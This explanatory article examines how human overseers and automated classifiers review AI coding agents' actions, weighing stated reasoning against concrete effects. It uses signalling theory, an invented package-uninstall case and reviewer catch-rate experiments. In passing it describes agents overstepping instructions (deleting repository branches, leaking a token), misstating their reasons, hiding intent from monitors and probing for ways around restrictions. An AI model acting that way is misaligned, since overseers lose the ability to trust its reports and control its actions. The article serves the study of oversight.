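# Should human overseers of AI actions judge stated reasoning or concrete effects?

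## What an overseer sees when approving an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that completes tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or edit files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, and excludes programs that only auto-complete code. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two such agents. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, runs commands, edits code and reports back. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 31% of developers said they used agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% said so (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

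Agents also make mistakes, and some of the damage is hard to reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Regulators want people to stay in control of such systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such rules assume oversight is feasible without specifying how it works in practice.

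The overseer is the person who decides whether an agent's action or finished work goes ahead, often the developer who set the task. The overseer can consider the agent's stated reasoning, which is anything it says about why it acts or what its action does. The overseer can also consider the action's concrete effects, which are changes in the world that anyone can observe without relying on the agent's word, such as a program's output, a deleted file or data sent over a network. The two often agree, but which one the overseer relies on matters when they disagree or when there is time to consider only one.

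### When a person can approve

An overseer's earliest chance to review an agent's work is before the agent changes anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source files until the user accepts the plan. The user can accept it and let the agent run, accept it but review every edit, or send it back for more work.

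Users can also approve actions one at a time through permission prompts, which let them allow or refuse an action before it runs. Tools differ in which actions require a prompt. In its manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the automatic setting that OpenAI documents, Codex prompts the user only before editing files outside the project folder or using the network.

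A developer who finds this tiresome can let the edits through and inspect the finished change. In a team, a colleague usually reviews the change as a pull request, a proposed code change with a description, before anyone merges it into the shared code. After release, the overseer can still watch how the software behaves and decide whether to keep or reverse the change.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from a single large technology company, and found that they oversaw agents at most of these points. They set limits on the agent beforehand, planned jointly with it, and reviewed its output afterwards. They rarely watched it live, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Several put a lot of effort into the plan and then treated it as an accurate representation of the work. One said he looked at the plan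 and the output and did not care what the agent did in between. That habit is efficient if agents stick to their plans, but a person who approves a plan is approving a description of work that has not happened yet.

### Four objects of judgement

When an overseer approves an agent's work, "what the agent did" can refer to any of up to four things on the screen, and they support different conclusions.

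The stated reasoning includes plans, summaries and code comments, and may include some of the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. All of this is the agent's own account, and it can be wrong without looking wrong. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues guessed, without measuring, that about a tenth of the time his agent misstated why it had done something, while sounding as confident as ever.

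The proposed action is the exact command or edit that will run if the overseer agrees. But its consequences depend on the state of the machine when it runs, including the current folder, the logged-in account, and what else is stored on the same disk.

The diff is a line-by-line display of what a change adds to and removes from files. On a pull request, according to GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests*, added lines appear in green with a plus sign and removed lines in red with a minus sign. Software computes this display by comparing two versions of the files, so it does not depend on the agent's honesty or its memory. (The agent's words can still get in, because any code comments it wrote appear among the added lines.)

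A diff therefore lies between words and effects. It accurately records what changed in a program's text, but the reader must still work out what the program will now do. If a diff raises a time limit from 30 to 60, users might wait an extra half minute or an extra half hour, depending on a function that may be in a file the diff does not show. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% had trouble with large changes or changes across many files.

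The concrete effects are what happens when the action or the code runs. Some of them never appear in the diff. For example, Wu and colleagues note that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a secret, without changing the resulting code. They therefore treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate checks, and they found that developers who are careful about one are not necessarily careful about the other.

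Many tools also offer a trace, a record of the agent's steps. It usually mixes logged actions with the agent's own descriptions of them, so it isn't a fifth kind of evidence. A hurried reader may not notice which parts are actions and which are descriptions.

### A constructed example: removing an unused package

This case is invented, but its tools behave as their documentation describes. A developer works on a small Python reporting program that used to draw charts with chartkit, a package of ready-made code. The program no longer uses chartkit, so the developer asks an agent to remove the package. They are working on a server that several teams share.

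| Object of judgement | What the overseer can see |
|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | "No file in this project imports chartkit, so I will uninstall it and remove it from the requirements." |
| Proposed action | `python -m pip uninstall --yes chartkit`, followed by an edit to `requirements.txt` |
| Diff | One line removed from `requirements.txt`: `- chartkit==2.4.1` |
| Concrete effects | The requirements file is one line shorter. The folder `/usr/local/lib/python3.12/site-packages/chartkit` is gone. That night another team's invoicing script, which imports chartkit, stops with an error. |

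The agent's statement is true, and the overseer can search the project, find no import of chartkit, and approve in good conscience. But the statement covers only this project, while the uninstall command acts on the whole Python installation. The statement is still the overseer's only source for what the agent took the task to be and what evidence it relied on. If the agent had confused chartkit with a similarly named package that the program needs, the overseer might have caught the mistake here before the command changed any files. An alert overseer might also notice the words "in this project" and wonder whether other projects use chartkit.

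The command names a package but omits an important fact, the location its files will be removed from. That depends on which Python installation is active. The same command would have been harmless in a virtual environment, a separate set of packages that belongs to one project. PyPA's *Externally Managed Environments* describes a safeguard for shared installations (PyPA, the Python Packaging Authority, maintains the standard packaging tools). The safeguard is a marker file that identifies an installation the package installer should not modify. But the marker is optional, and the server in this example runs a copy of Python compiled from source code, which does not have the marker by default.

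Normally pip, the package installer, lists the files and folders it is about to delete and waits for an answer, as PyPA's *pip uninstall* shows. That list comes from the tool that does the deleting, without any help from the agent, and would have shown the overseer the shared folder before the deletion. The command's `--yes` option skips the question. This is useful in scripts, where nobody is at the keyboard to answer, but here it removes the only preview of the effects.

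The diff is accurate and complete for the project, but it cannot show the deletion of the shared folder, which lies outside the project. A colleague who opens the pull request the next morning finds a description about an unused package and a single deleted line that matches it. The project's tests also pass, because the project does not use chartkit. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked an agent's work by asking whether it fitted the reasons the agent gave, and this change would pass that check.

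Only the effects reveal the problem, and even they need interpreting. A list of deleted paths does not show which programs needed them or whether the deletion was wrong. If the developer had asked to remove chartkit from the entire server, the same list would show that the agent had done its job. To judge an effect, the overseer should compare it with what the user asked for, which is not the same as the agent's reason for acting. The harm that people will care about is the broken invoicing script, and nobody can observe that until that night.

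By then, restoring one of Claude Code's saved snapshots would bring back the line in the requirements file but not the missing package. Anthropic warns that these snapshots cover edits made with the agent's own editing tools but not files that shell commands changed.

### Catch rates and false alarms

To compare ways of reviewing, researchers need to count both misses and false alarms. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share the reviewer lets through. If a reviewer refuses 15 of 20 harmful commands, the catch rate is 75% and the miss rate is 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops.

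A reviewer's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous action but also blocks every useful one. Anthropic saw a milder form of this problem when it built a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block Claude Code's actions. One version it tried saw only the agent's commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions of those tested, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

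The classifier that Anthropic released works in two stages, and the figures show what a trade between the two errors looks like. The first stage is quick and suspicious. It missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary use. The second stage takes a slower look at whatever the first has flagged. With both in place, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (The set of overstepping actions had only 52 members, so a few cases either way would move the miss rates a good deal.)

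When harmful actions are rare, false alarms matter more than their rate suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the first stage's rates, the reviewer stops about 850 harmless actions and 9 dangerous ones, so roughly one alarm in 90 is real. At the rates for both stages together, it stops about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones, so one alarm in six is real. People answering the alarms will probably take them more seriously when one in six is real.

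### Reasons, effects, or neither

One option is to base approval on the agent's stated reasons. An overseer can read them before the agent acts, and they can reveal a misunderstanding or a bad aim behind an action that looks ordinary. In the package example, an overseer who read closely had a chance to ask about other projects while the folder still existed.

The opposing view is that approval should rest on effects, because an agent can talk a reviewer into a mistake. Anthropic says it removes the agent's prose from what the classifier reads for this reason, so that the classifier will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". That wording is slightly inaccurate, since the classifier rules on a command before it runs. The classifier is instructed to assess real-world impact, but it has to predict that impact from the text of the command and the conversation so far.

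Others would check both reasoning and actions. Anthropic calls action checks and chain-of-thought monitoring complementary, because an agent that conceals its reasoning may still propose an action that breaks a rule, while one whose actions look harmless may reveal harmful intent in its reasoning. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) warn that OpenAI's machine reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, and they want chain-of-thought monitoring alongside it.

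The last answer is that people should review much less. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where Codex may act freely. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and refused 7, and only 3 ended with a question to the user. Anthropic has moved the same way, announcing in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several plans would start with a classifier in charge of approvals. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

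The question still applies when a machine does the reviewing, because someone has to decide what the machine reads. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the agent's visible updates, its tool calls, their outputs and the exact request among the reviewer's inputs, and leaves out only the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's commentary. When Anthropic tested adding the commentary back, the classifier got worse at judging overstepping actions, but the test also added back the tool outputs, so the commentary may not be the only cause.

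## Theoretical arguments for judging reasons and for judging effects

An overseer learns something from an agent's account of an action only if the agent would probably have described a harmful action differently. Economists have worked out when this is true, mostly for people such as salespeople and job applicants, who know more than their listeners and stand to gain from what the listeners decide. Training that rewarded finished tasks, or answers that human raters liked, is enough to put an AI agent in the same position, even if the agent doesn't want anything in the way a person does.

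### When talk is cheap

Economists call talk "cheap" when a statement costs the speaker nothing, does not commit the speaker to anything, and cannot be checked by the listener. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer who must put a recruit, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happy only in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her word for it. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer will learn nothing from what may be exactly the same words.

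Often the two sides' interests differ only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker can then still tell the listener which of a few ranges the truth lies in, but nothing more exact. Their standard model can be restated for an agent that requests access to a company's files. Suppose the agent's task needs some share of the files, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, and only the agent knows the figure. The overseer wants to grant exactly that share. The agent benefits from having room to spare, so it prefers 10 percentage points more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual grant and the one it prefers.

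Exact figures are useless here. If the overseer believed them, an agent that needed 25% would ask for 35%, and if the overseer started subtracting 10 points, agents would start adding 20. But the agent can still convey something by saying only "under 30%" or "over 30%". The overseer then grants the middle of the stated range, which is 15% or 65%. An agent that needs 25% would like 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so exaggerating would leave it worse off than telling the truth. If the agent wanted just 1 point more than it needed, it could distinguish up to seven ranges, but if it wanted 25 or more extra points, it could convey nothing.

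According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when two sides' interests are directly opposed, talking leaves them no better off than babbling, which means sending messages unrelated to the truth. Farrell and Rabin add that it is always consistent for a listener to ignore everything a speaker says, even when their interests are the same, because a speaker who is ignored has no reason to say anything useful. But they think people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, which seems a sensible habit for an overseer too.

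*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which human speakers revealed more than the theory predicts, while listeners sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. An overseer who relies on experience with colleagues to decide how much to believe an agent could err in either direction.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human ratings produces something closer to persuasion, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) define it, and rejects babbling as a description of what language models do. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory implies that a speaker can sway a fully rational listener who knows exactly how the speaker chooses reports. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed changes are good, and the overseer approves any change that is at least as likely to be good as bad. Without a report, the overseer refuses all 100.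 If the agent reports "sound" for all 30 good changes and for 30 of the 70 bad ones, a change with that report is good half the time, so the overseer approves all 60, including the 30 bad ones.

Whether ratings push real agents that far is an empirical question, since raters can also check answers and mark down false ones. *The Compliance Gap* also points out that, however the training turns out, even a careful reader cannot recover from a text the part of an agent's behaviour that left no trace in it.

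### Claims that a listener can check

The conclusion changes if the speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples afterwards and would detect a false label. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have gained by saying seven. The buyer should likewise assume that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

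An overseer can read an agent's report the same way. If the agent writes that the tests for one module pass, a sceptical overseer assumes that the other tests failed or never ran. This only works for claims specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world with facts such as where the doctor went to medical school. An agent's claim that "this change is safe" is like the boast, whereas the overseer can check "no file under this folder imports chartkit" with one search.

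Full disclosure also depends on how much the listener can take in. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result as Grossman for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport it. When the buyer can absorb only some of the data, however, Milgrom finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable pieces. An overseer with two minutes to review a log of 400 steps is much like that buyer, and may receive a summary that is accurate but includes only the ten most reassuring facts.

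*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the pressure to disclose also fails when the listener is unsure what the speaker knows, because silence could then mean ignorance. This happened with the agent that uninstalled chartkit from a shared server. It said nothing about other projects, probably because it had never looked at them. Its interests may have matched the developer's perfectly, but its statement would have been the same whether or not another team needed the package.

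Most real statements fall between cheap talk and disclosure that cannot be false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models these cases by giving lies a cost, which might come from random audits with penalties, as in taxation. When lying costs little, many speakers make the same inflated claims. As the cost rises, their claims get closer to the truth. At moderate costs, nearly everyone exaggerates and listeners discount what they hear, so a speaker who reports plainly seems worse than they are.

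For agents, this suggests that occasional checks on effects could make statements more informative even where nobody checks them, but only if being caught has consequences, for example in the agent's next round of training. However, *Verification Required* (2026) sets up a game between language models in which a sender is penalized if a perfect check contradicts its claim, which makes omission more attractive than lying. Auditors of an agent's reports should therefore look for omissions as well as false claims.

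### A worked example with one harmful action in 1,000

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change an overseer's belief that an action is harmful. The overseer multiplies the initial odds that the action is harmful by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the action is harmful divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is harmless.

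In this example, 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, so 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The table compares a check on effects, which flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, with two kinds of rationale. All the rates are invented.

| What the overseer sees | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Chance that such an action is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
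| A rationale that agents offer for 95% of actions of either kind | 95 | 94,905 | 0.1% |
| A flag from the check | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| A pass from the check | 10 | 98,901 | 0.01% |
| A rationale that agents offer for 60% of harmful and 95% of harmless actions | 60 | 94,905 | 0.06% |
| No such rationale, at those same rates | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% |

If agents offer a rationale equally often for both kinds of action, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 0.1%. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral. It leaves every prior belief unchanged, even if the rationale is fluent, true and reassuring to the overseer.

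A flag from the check multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 90, though about 11 of every 12 flagged actions are still harmless. A pass divides the odds by about 10. An overseer who refused every flagged action would let through 10 harmful actions instead of 100, but would also block 999 harmless ones.

This comparison favours effects partly because of the assumption that the rationale is useless. In the last two rows, agents sometimes fail to produce a good rationale for a harmful action, so an overseer who insists on one stops only 40% of the harm, but also only 5% of the harmless work. This filter may get worse with use, because refusing actions that lack a good rationale gives developers an incentive to train agents that always supply one. The share of harmful actions with a good rationale would then drift from 60% towards 95%.

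A check on effects can be just as uninformative. The tests in the chartkit project pass whether or not another team uses the shared folder, so their likelihood ratio for that harm is also 1. The 90% in the table is useful only if it holds for the kinds of harm the overseer actually faces. However, effects are usually harder to fake. An agent can easily write "the folder is still there", but it can't easily falsify a directory listing from an independent tool.

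### The case for judging reasons

Effects often appear too late for an overseer to act on them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people need to assess an agent's work while it is running, because its mistakes can be costly or irreversible. If an agent deletes the only backup, an overseer who waited to see the effect can no longer prevent the loss. In the chartkit example, the broken invoicing script was discovered only that night. Other faults appear only in a leap year or when someone places an unusually large order. Undo and sandboxes help where they exist, but an email already sent to a customer can't be taken back.

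A good result can also come from a bad process. Suppose an agent must delete the older of two backups. It deletes the one whose name comes first alphabetically, which happens to be the older one. An overseer who looks only at the disk sees that the correct backup was deleted, but one who reads the agent's explanation, "I removed the first file in the list", knows that the next deletion could destroy the wrong backup.

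People are bad at ignoring results when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described decisions to students and varied only the outcome. In one case, a surgeon chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the surgeon's thinking as better when the patient lived than when he died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions. The students whom the researchers asked agreed that the outcome should not count, but it had influenced their ratings.

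*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the same flaw in studies that call reliance on AI appropriate only when the AI turns out to be right. If a lender follows the same advice on two identical loan applications and only one borrower defaults, the lender's reliance counts as appropriate in one case but not the other. Fok and Weld would instead judge both decisions by whether the lender had good reason to expect the AI to do better than a person.

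This argument is weaker for AI agents than it looks. Baron and Hershey's students got the facts, including the 8% death rate, from the experimenters, but an overseer often gets them from the agent it is judging. A judge who cannot see how someone decided learns something from the result, and a lot from a long record of results. One death is little evidence about a surgeon's skill or judgment, but thirty deaths in a hundred operations of this kind would be considerable evidence.

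Research on accountability is mixed. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they expect to justify how they reached a decision than when they expect to justify only its outcome. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) found that forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods, however, shared more useful knowledge with others. The forecasters also had clear, repeated results to learn from, which overseers of rare, delayed harms lack.

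AI researchers have a similar debate about training. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each correct step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school mathematics problems in 2022. Final answers were about equally accurate with both methods, but models trained only on outcomes more often reached a right answer through wrong steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. The model trained on step-by-step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, against 72% for the one trained on final answers. The safety argument for process supervision is that outcome supervision rewards any route to the result, including routes the developer would have forbidden.

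But process supervision supports checking an agent's reasons rather than taking its word for them. The labellers checked whether each step in a proof was valid, which they could do by reading it. An agent that says "I deleted the folder because nothing used it" is making a claim about a server, so applying the labellers' method would mean confirming that nothing used the folder. A log of the agent's searches is better evidence of its process than its own description of them.

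Overseers most need to know an agent's reasons when they are deciding about the future. Suppose an agent tries to open a file of passwords and the system refuses. The attempt has changed nothing, so there is no effect to judge. A clearer instruction may be enough if the agent mistook the file for a settings file, but the overseer should end the session if it was looking for a way around a restriction. What the agent is trying to do also matters more when an overseer accepts a whole plan, or tells a tool to stop asking about a type of command, than in a single approval, because the overseer is approving many actions that have not happened yet.

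Claims about intentions are among the easiest to fake, since an overseer cannot look intentions up. Almost any agent might write that it opened the password file by mistake, so that explanation does little to reassure. But very few harmless agents would write that they were trying to get around a restriction, so an overseer learns a lot from that admission. Stated reasons can therefore justify a refusal more easily than an approval.

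### What checks on effects can miss

Testing checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to finish. Testers pick a few inputs and hope the program handles the rest similarly. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain.

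Statistics can put an upper limit on a tested program's failure rate. If a program passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from the conditions it will meet in use, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day for a program that runs a million times daily. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and testers can't include inputs that nobody thought of. Mitchell and colleagues think this problem is worse for agents than for ordinary software, because developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance and so can't list every sequence of actions. Testing many steps also costs more than testing one answer.

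Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that no tool, however clever, can read every program and always determine correctly what it will do. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever delete the payroll file. For any program P that never touches that file, someone could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, deletes the file. Running the checker on the new program would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. Rice showed that the same holds for every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack.

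The theorem applies only to a procedure that must be right about every possible program. It is still possible to prove that a particular program leaves the payroll file alone, or to build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". An overseer can reject every program the checker can't decide and accept that some of them will be harmless.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

If an agent's unsupported statements carry little information and full checks take a lot of work, the most useful thing it can say may be whatever makes checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance (accepting an AI output that is wrong) only if reading it takes much less effort than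 solving the problem unaided.

They tested the idea with mazes in which a simulated AI suggested one of four exits. Highlighting a path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones, which people could more easily solve themselves. Writing the same path as a list of moves did not help at any size. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit, though that is a very small group.

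The same trade-off applies to checking an agent's actions. At the rates in the worked example, where 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and a check catches 90% of harmful actions, a check prevents harm about once in 1,100 uses. If the check takes two minutes, it saves time overall only if a harmful action would take more than about 37 hours to repair, ignoring time lost to false alarms. If a good explanation cuts the check to ten seconds, the threshold falls to about three hours. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) similarly suggests that people may accept a model's output unchecked when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

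Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people beat both the AI and their own unaided performance only when they make the answer easier to verify. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did so.

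In the chartkit case, the developer could verify in seconds that the project did not import the package, but that did not settle whether the uninstall was safe. On this view, a better explanation would have named the folder the uninstall would delete and listed the other programs on the server that imported the package. The developer could have confirmed both before approving. Even then, finding the invoicing script would show that the uninstall was harmful, but finding nothing would not prove it safe, because the search might have missed something. Fok and Weld describe the same asymmetry in mazes, where an illegal path does not prove that no legal one exists.

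Before an irreversible action, an explanation can give the overseer something to check. An agent that proposes to delete old branches from a repository could list any work on them that exists nowhere else. For faults that appear only under rare conditions, the agent might supply a proof. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula published in 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys a stated safety rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof without having to trust the supplier. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the supplier does the hard work of finding a proof and need not succeed for every program. The proof covers only the stated rule, so someone still has to choose the right one.

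*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) generalises this approach, combining structured reasoning with limited checking as a middle way between cheap talk and costly signals. In the worked example, the rationale then has the same likelihood ratio as the check, because an agent with a harmful action would struggle to give reasons that pass it.

The backups are a harder case. Suppose the agent says that it deleted the older file and gives both dates. The overseer can confirm this quickly and will be right to accept the deletion, even if the agent really chose by alphabetical order. Fok and Weld accept this consequence, arguing that for a single decision it matters less whether an explanation is faithful (describes how the AI actually reached its answer) than whether it can be verified. But if the agent did choose alphabetically, an overseer who relies on its explanation will be wrong about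 what it will do with the next pair of files. The password file is harder still, because the overseer can't check a claim about why the agent opened it the way one can check a path through a maze. The overseer can only compare the claim with what the agent did before and afterwards.

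## Experiments on how often reviewers miss harmful code and commands

Judging an agent by its actions works only if people recognise the harmful ones. Researchers have tested this by planting dangerous commands or faulty code and counting how many reviewers object. The share who objected ranged from 3% to almost 90%, partly because the planted commands and code differed greatly between experiments.

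Some experiments planted conspicuous dangers, such as a command that would wipe a disk, which most developers would recognise if they read it. Others planted ordinary vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could later exploit. These look like normal code, so reviewers usually need some knowledge of security to spot them. Deliberately disguised patches are even harder to spot because they are written to get past review. The best-known test of such patches on real reviewers was a University of Minnesota study of the Linux kernel. The researchers withdrew their paper in 2021 after kernel developers objected to the experiment. None of the experiments described below tested disguised patches, so their results probably overstate how often reviewers would catch an agent that is trying to deceive them.

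### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026 to explain why it was making an automated check the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

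Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With so many testers, the sampling error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check let through. It follows that both stopped 137 and that 110 got past both. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. Having these testers review what the check let through would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

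Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's blocking rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, a loss of attention to a repeated, usually harmless signal. Anthropic had already described "approval fatigue" among its users when it introduced the check. But the company does not report how many testers were in each group, or whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the drop comes from differences between the testers in the two groups.

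Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers either, which makes 13.6% hard to interpret. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate too, they would have been nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts. Their approval would also have been weak evidence of safety, since they would have approved 86% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 of all commands were dangerous, about 0.9 in 1,000 of the approved commands would still be dangerous.

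The obvious objection to this experiment is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing at risk. A tester who read the command carefully might have decided that it could do no harm in a test environment. The vendor recorded what testers clicked, which doesn't show whether they never read the command or read it and didn't care. Developers with a real database at risk might be more careful. But they answer prompts for months rather than for one session, so they have more time to become habituated. It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. They are described as professional testers in the text of the announcement but as paid developers in Anthropic's chart.

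Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting the automated check that did so well. Its announcement did not list the commands it used, and the 89% depends heavily on that choice. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the automated checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. In one example, the checker approved an agent's proposal to delete another user's files. Both results can be true, because a command can go beyond the user's request without looking dangerous. But the 89% is a catch rate for conspicuous dangers, and we shouldn't expect it in a case like the shared chartkit folder.

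The human figure is for conspicuous dangers too, which makes it more worrying. These were the commands that reviewers should have found easiest.

### Reviewers who expect danger

People catch far more threats when they are looking for them. Informal evidence comes from a browser game in which the player oversees an AI coding agent and approves or denies its commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed a third of the threats on average. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only roughly that share.

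The commands and the people both differed, so the gap has more than one possible cause. But players who had seconds to decide recognised most of the blatant dangers, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the testers' result. It seems likelier that the testers weren't reading the prompts or didn't think they mattered.

Knowing that threats were coming helped players less when the threats were less blatant. Players missed 23.8% of commands that made lasting changes to the machine's settings, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that accessed things the task did not need, such as stored passwords.

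Wauters acknowledges that the game makes human reviewers look better than they would at work, because about 34% of its commands were threats and players knew this. Refusing a command at random is right about a third of the time in the game but almost always wrong at work, where developers soon learn to stop doing it. Even in the game, catching threats often meant blocking safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one harmless command 59% of the time, and 7% of players approved everything.

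Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end of each game. Fatigue could explain the rise, but Wauters points out that players may also have rushed as time ran out. The players had volunteered for a game about catching rogue agents, which is another reason to treat the numbers as a rough guide.

Two controlled experiments also showed people a high share of bad requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The 20 who used a conventional prompt saw only a short description of the next action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one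 version, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's tasks.

| Experiment | Share of harmful items | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | 66% | Not reported overall |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |

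In all three studies where danger was common, people caught at least three times as large a share of it as Anthropic's testers did. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when they find danger more often, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish that. The catch rate in the last row is also lower than in the two rows above it, even though half the requests in that study were unsafe.

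The likely reason is that many of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful only because of something the agent had done several steps earlier, which the conventional prompt did not show. A volunteer could read every word of such a prompt and have no reason to refuse. Volunteers who saw the conventional prompt therefore approved 55% of unsafe requests partly because they lacked information, not only because they were inattentive.

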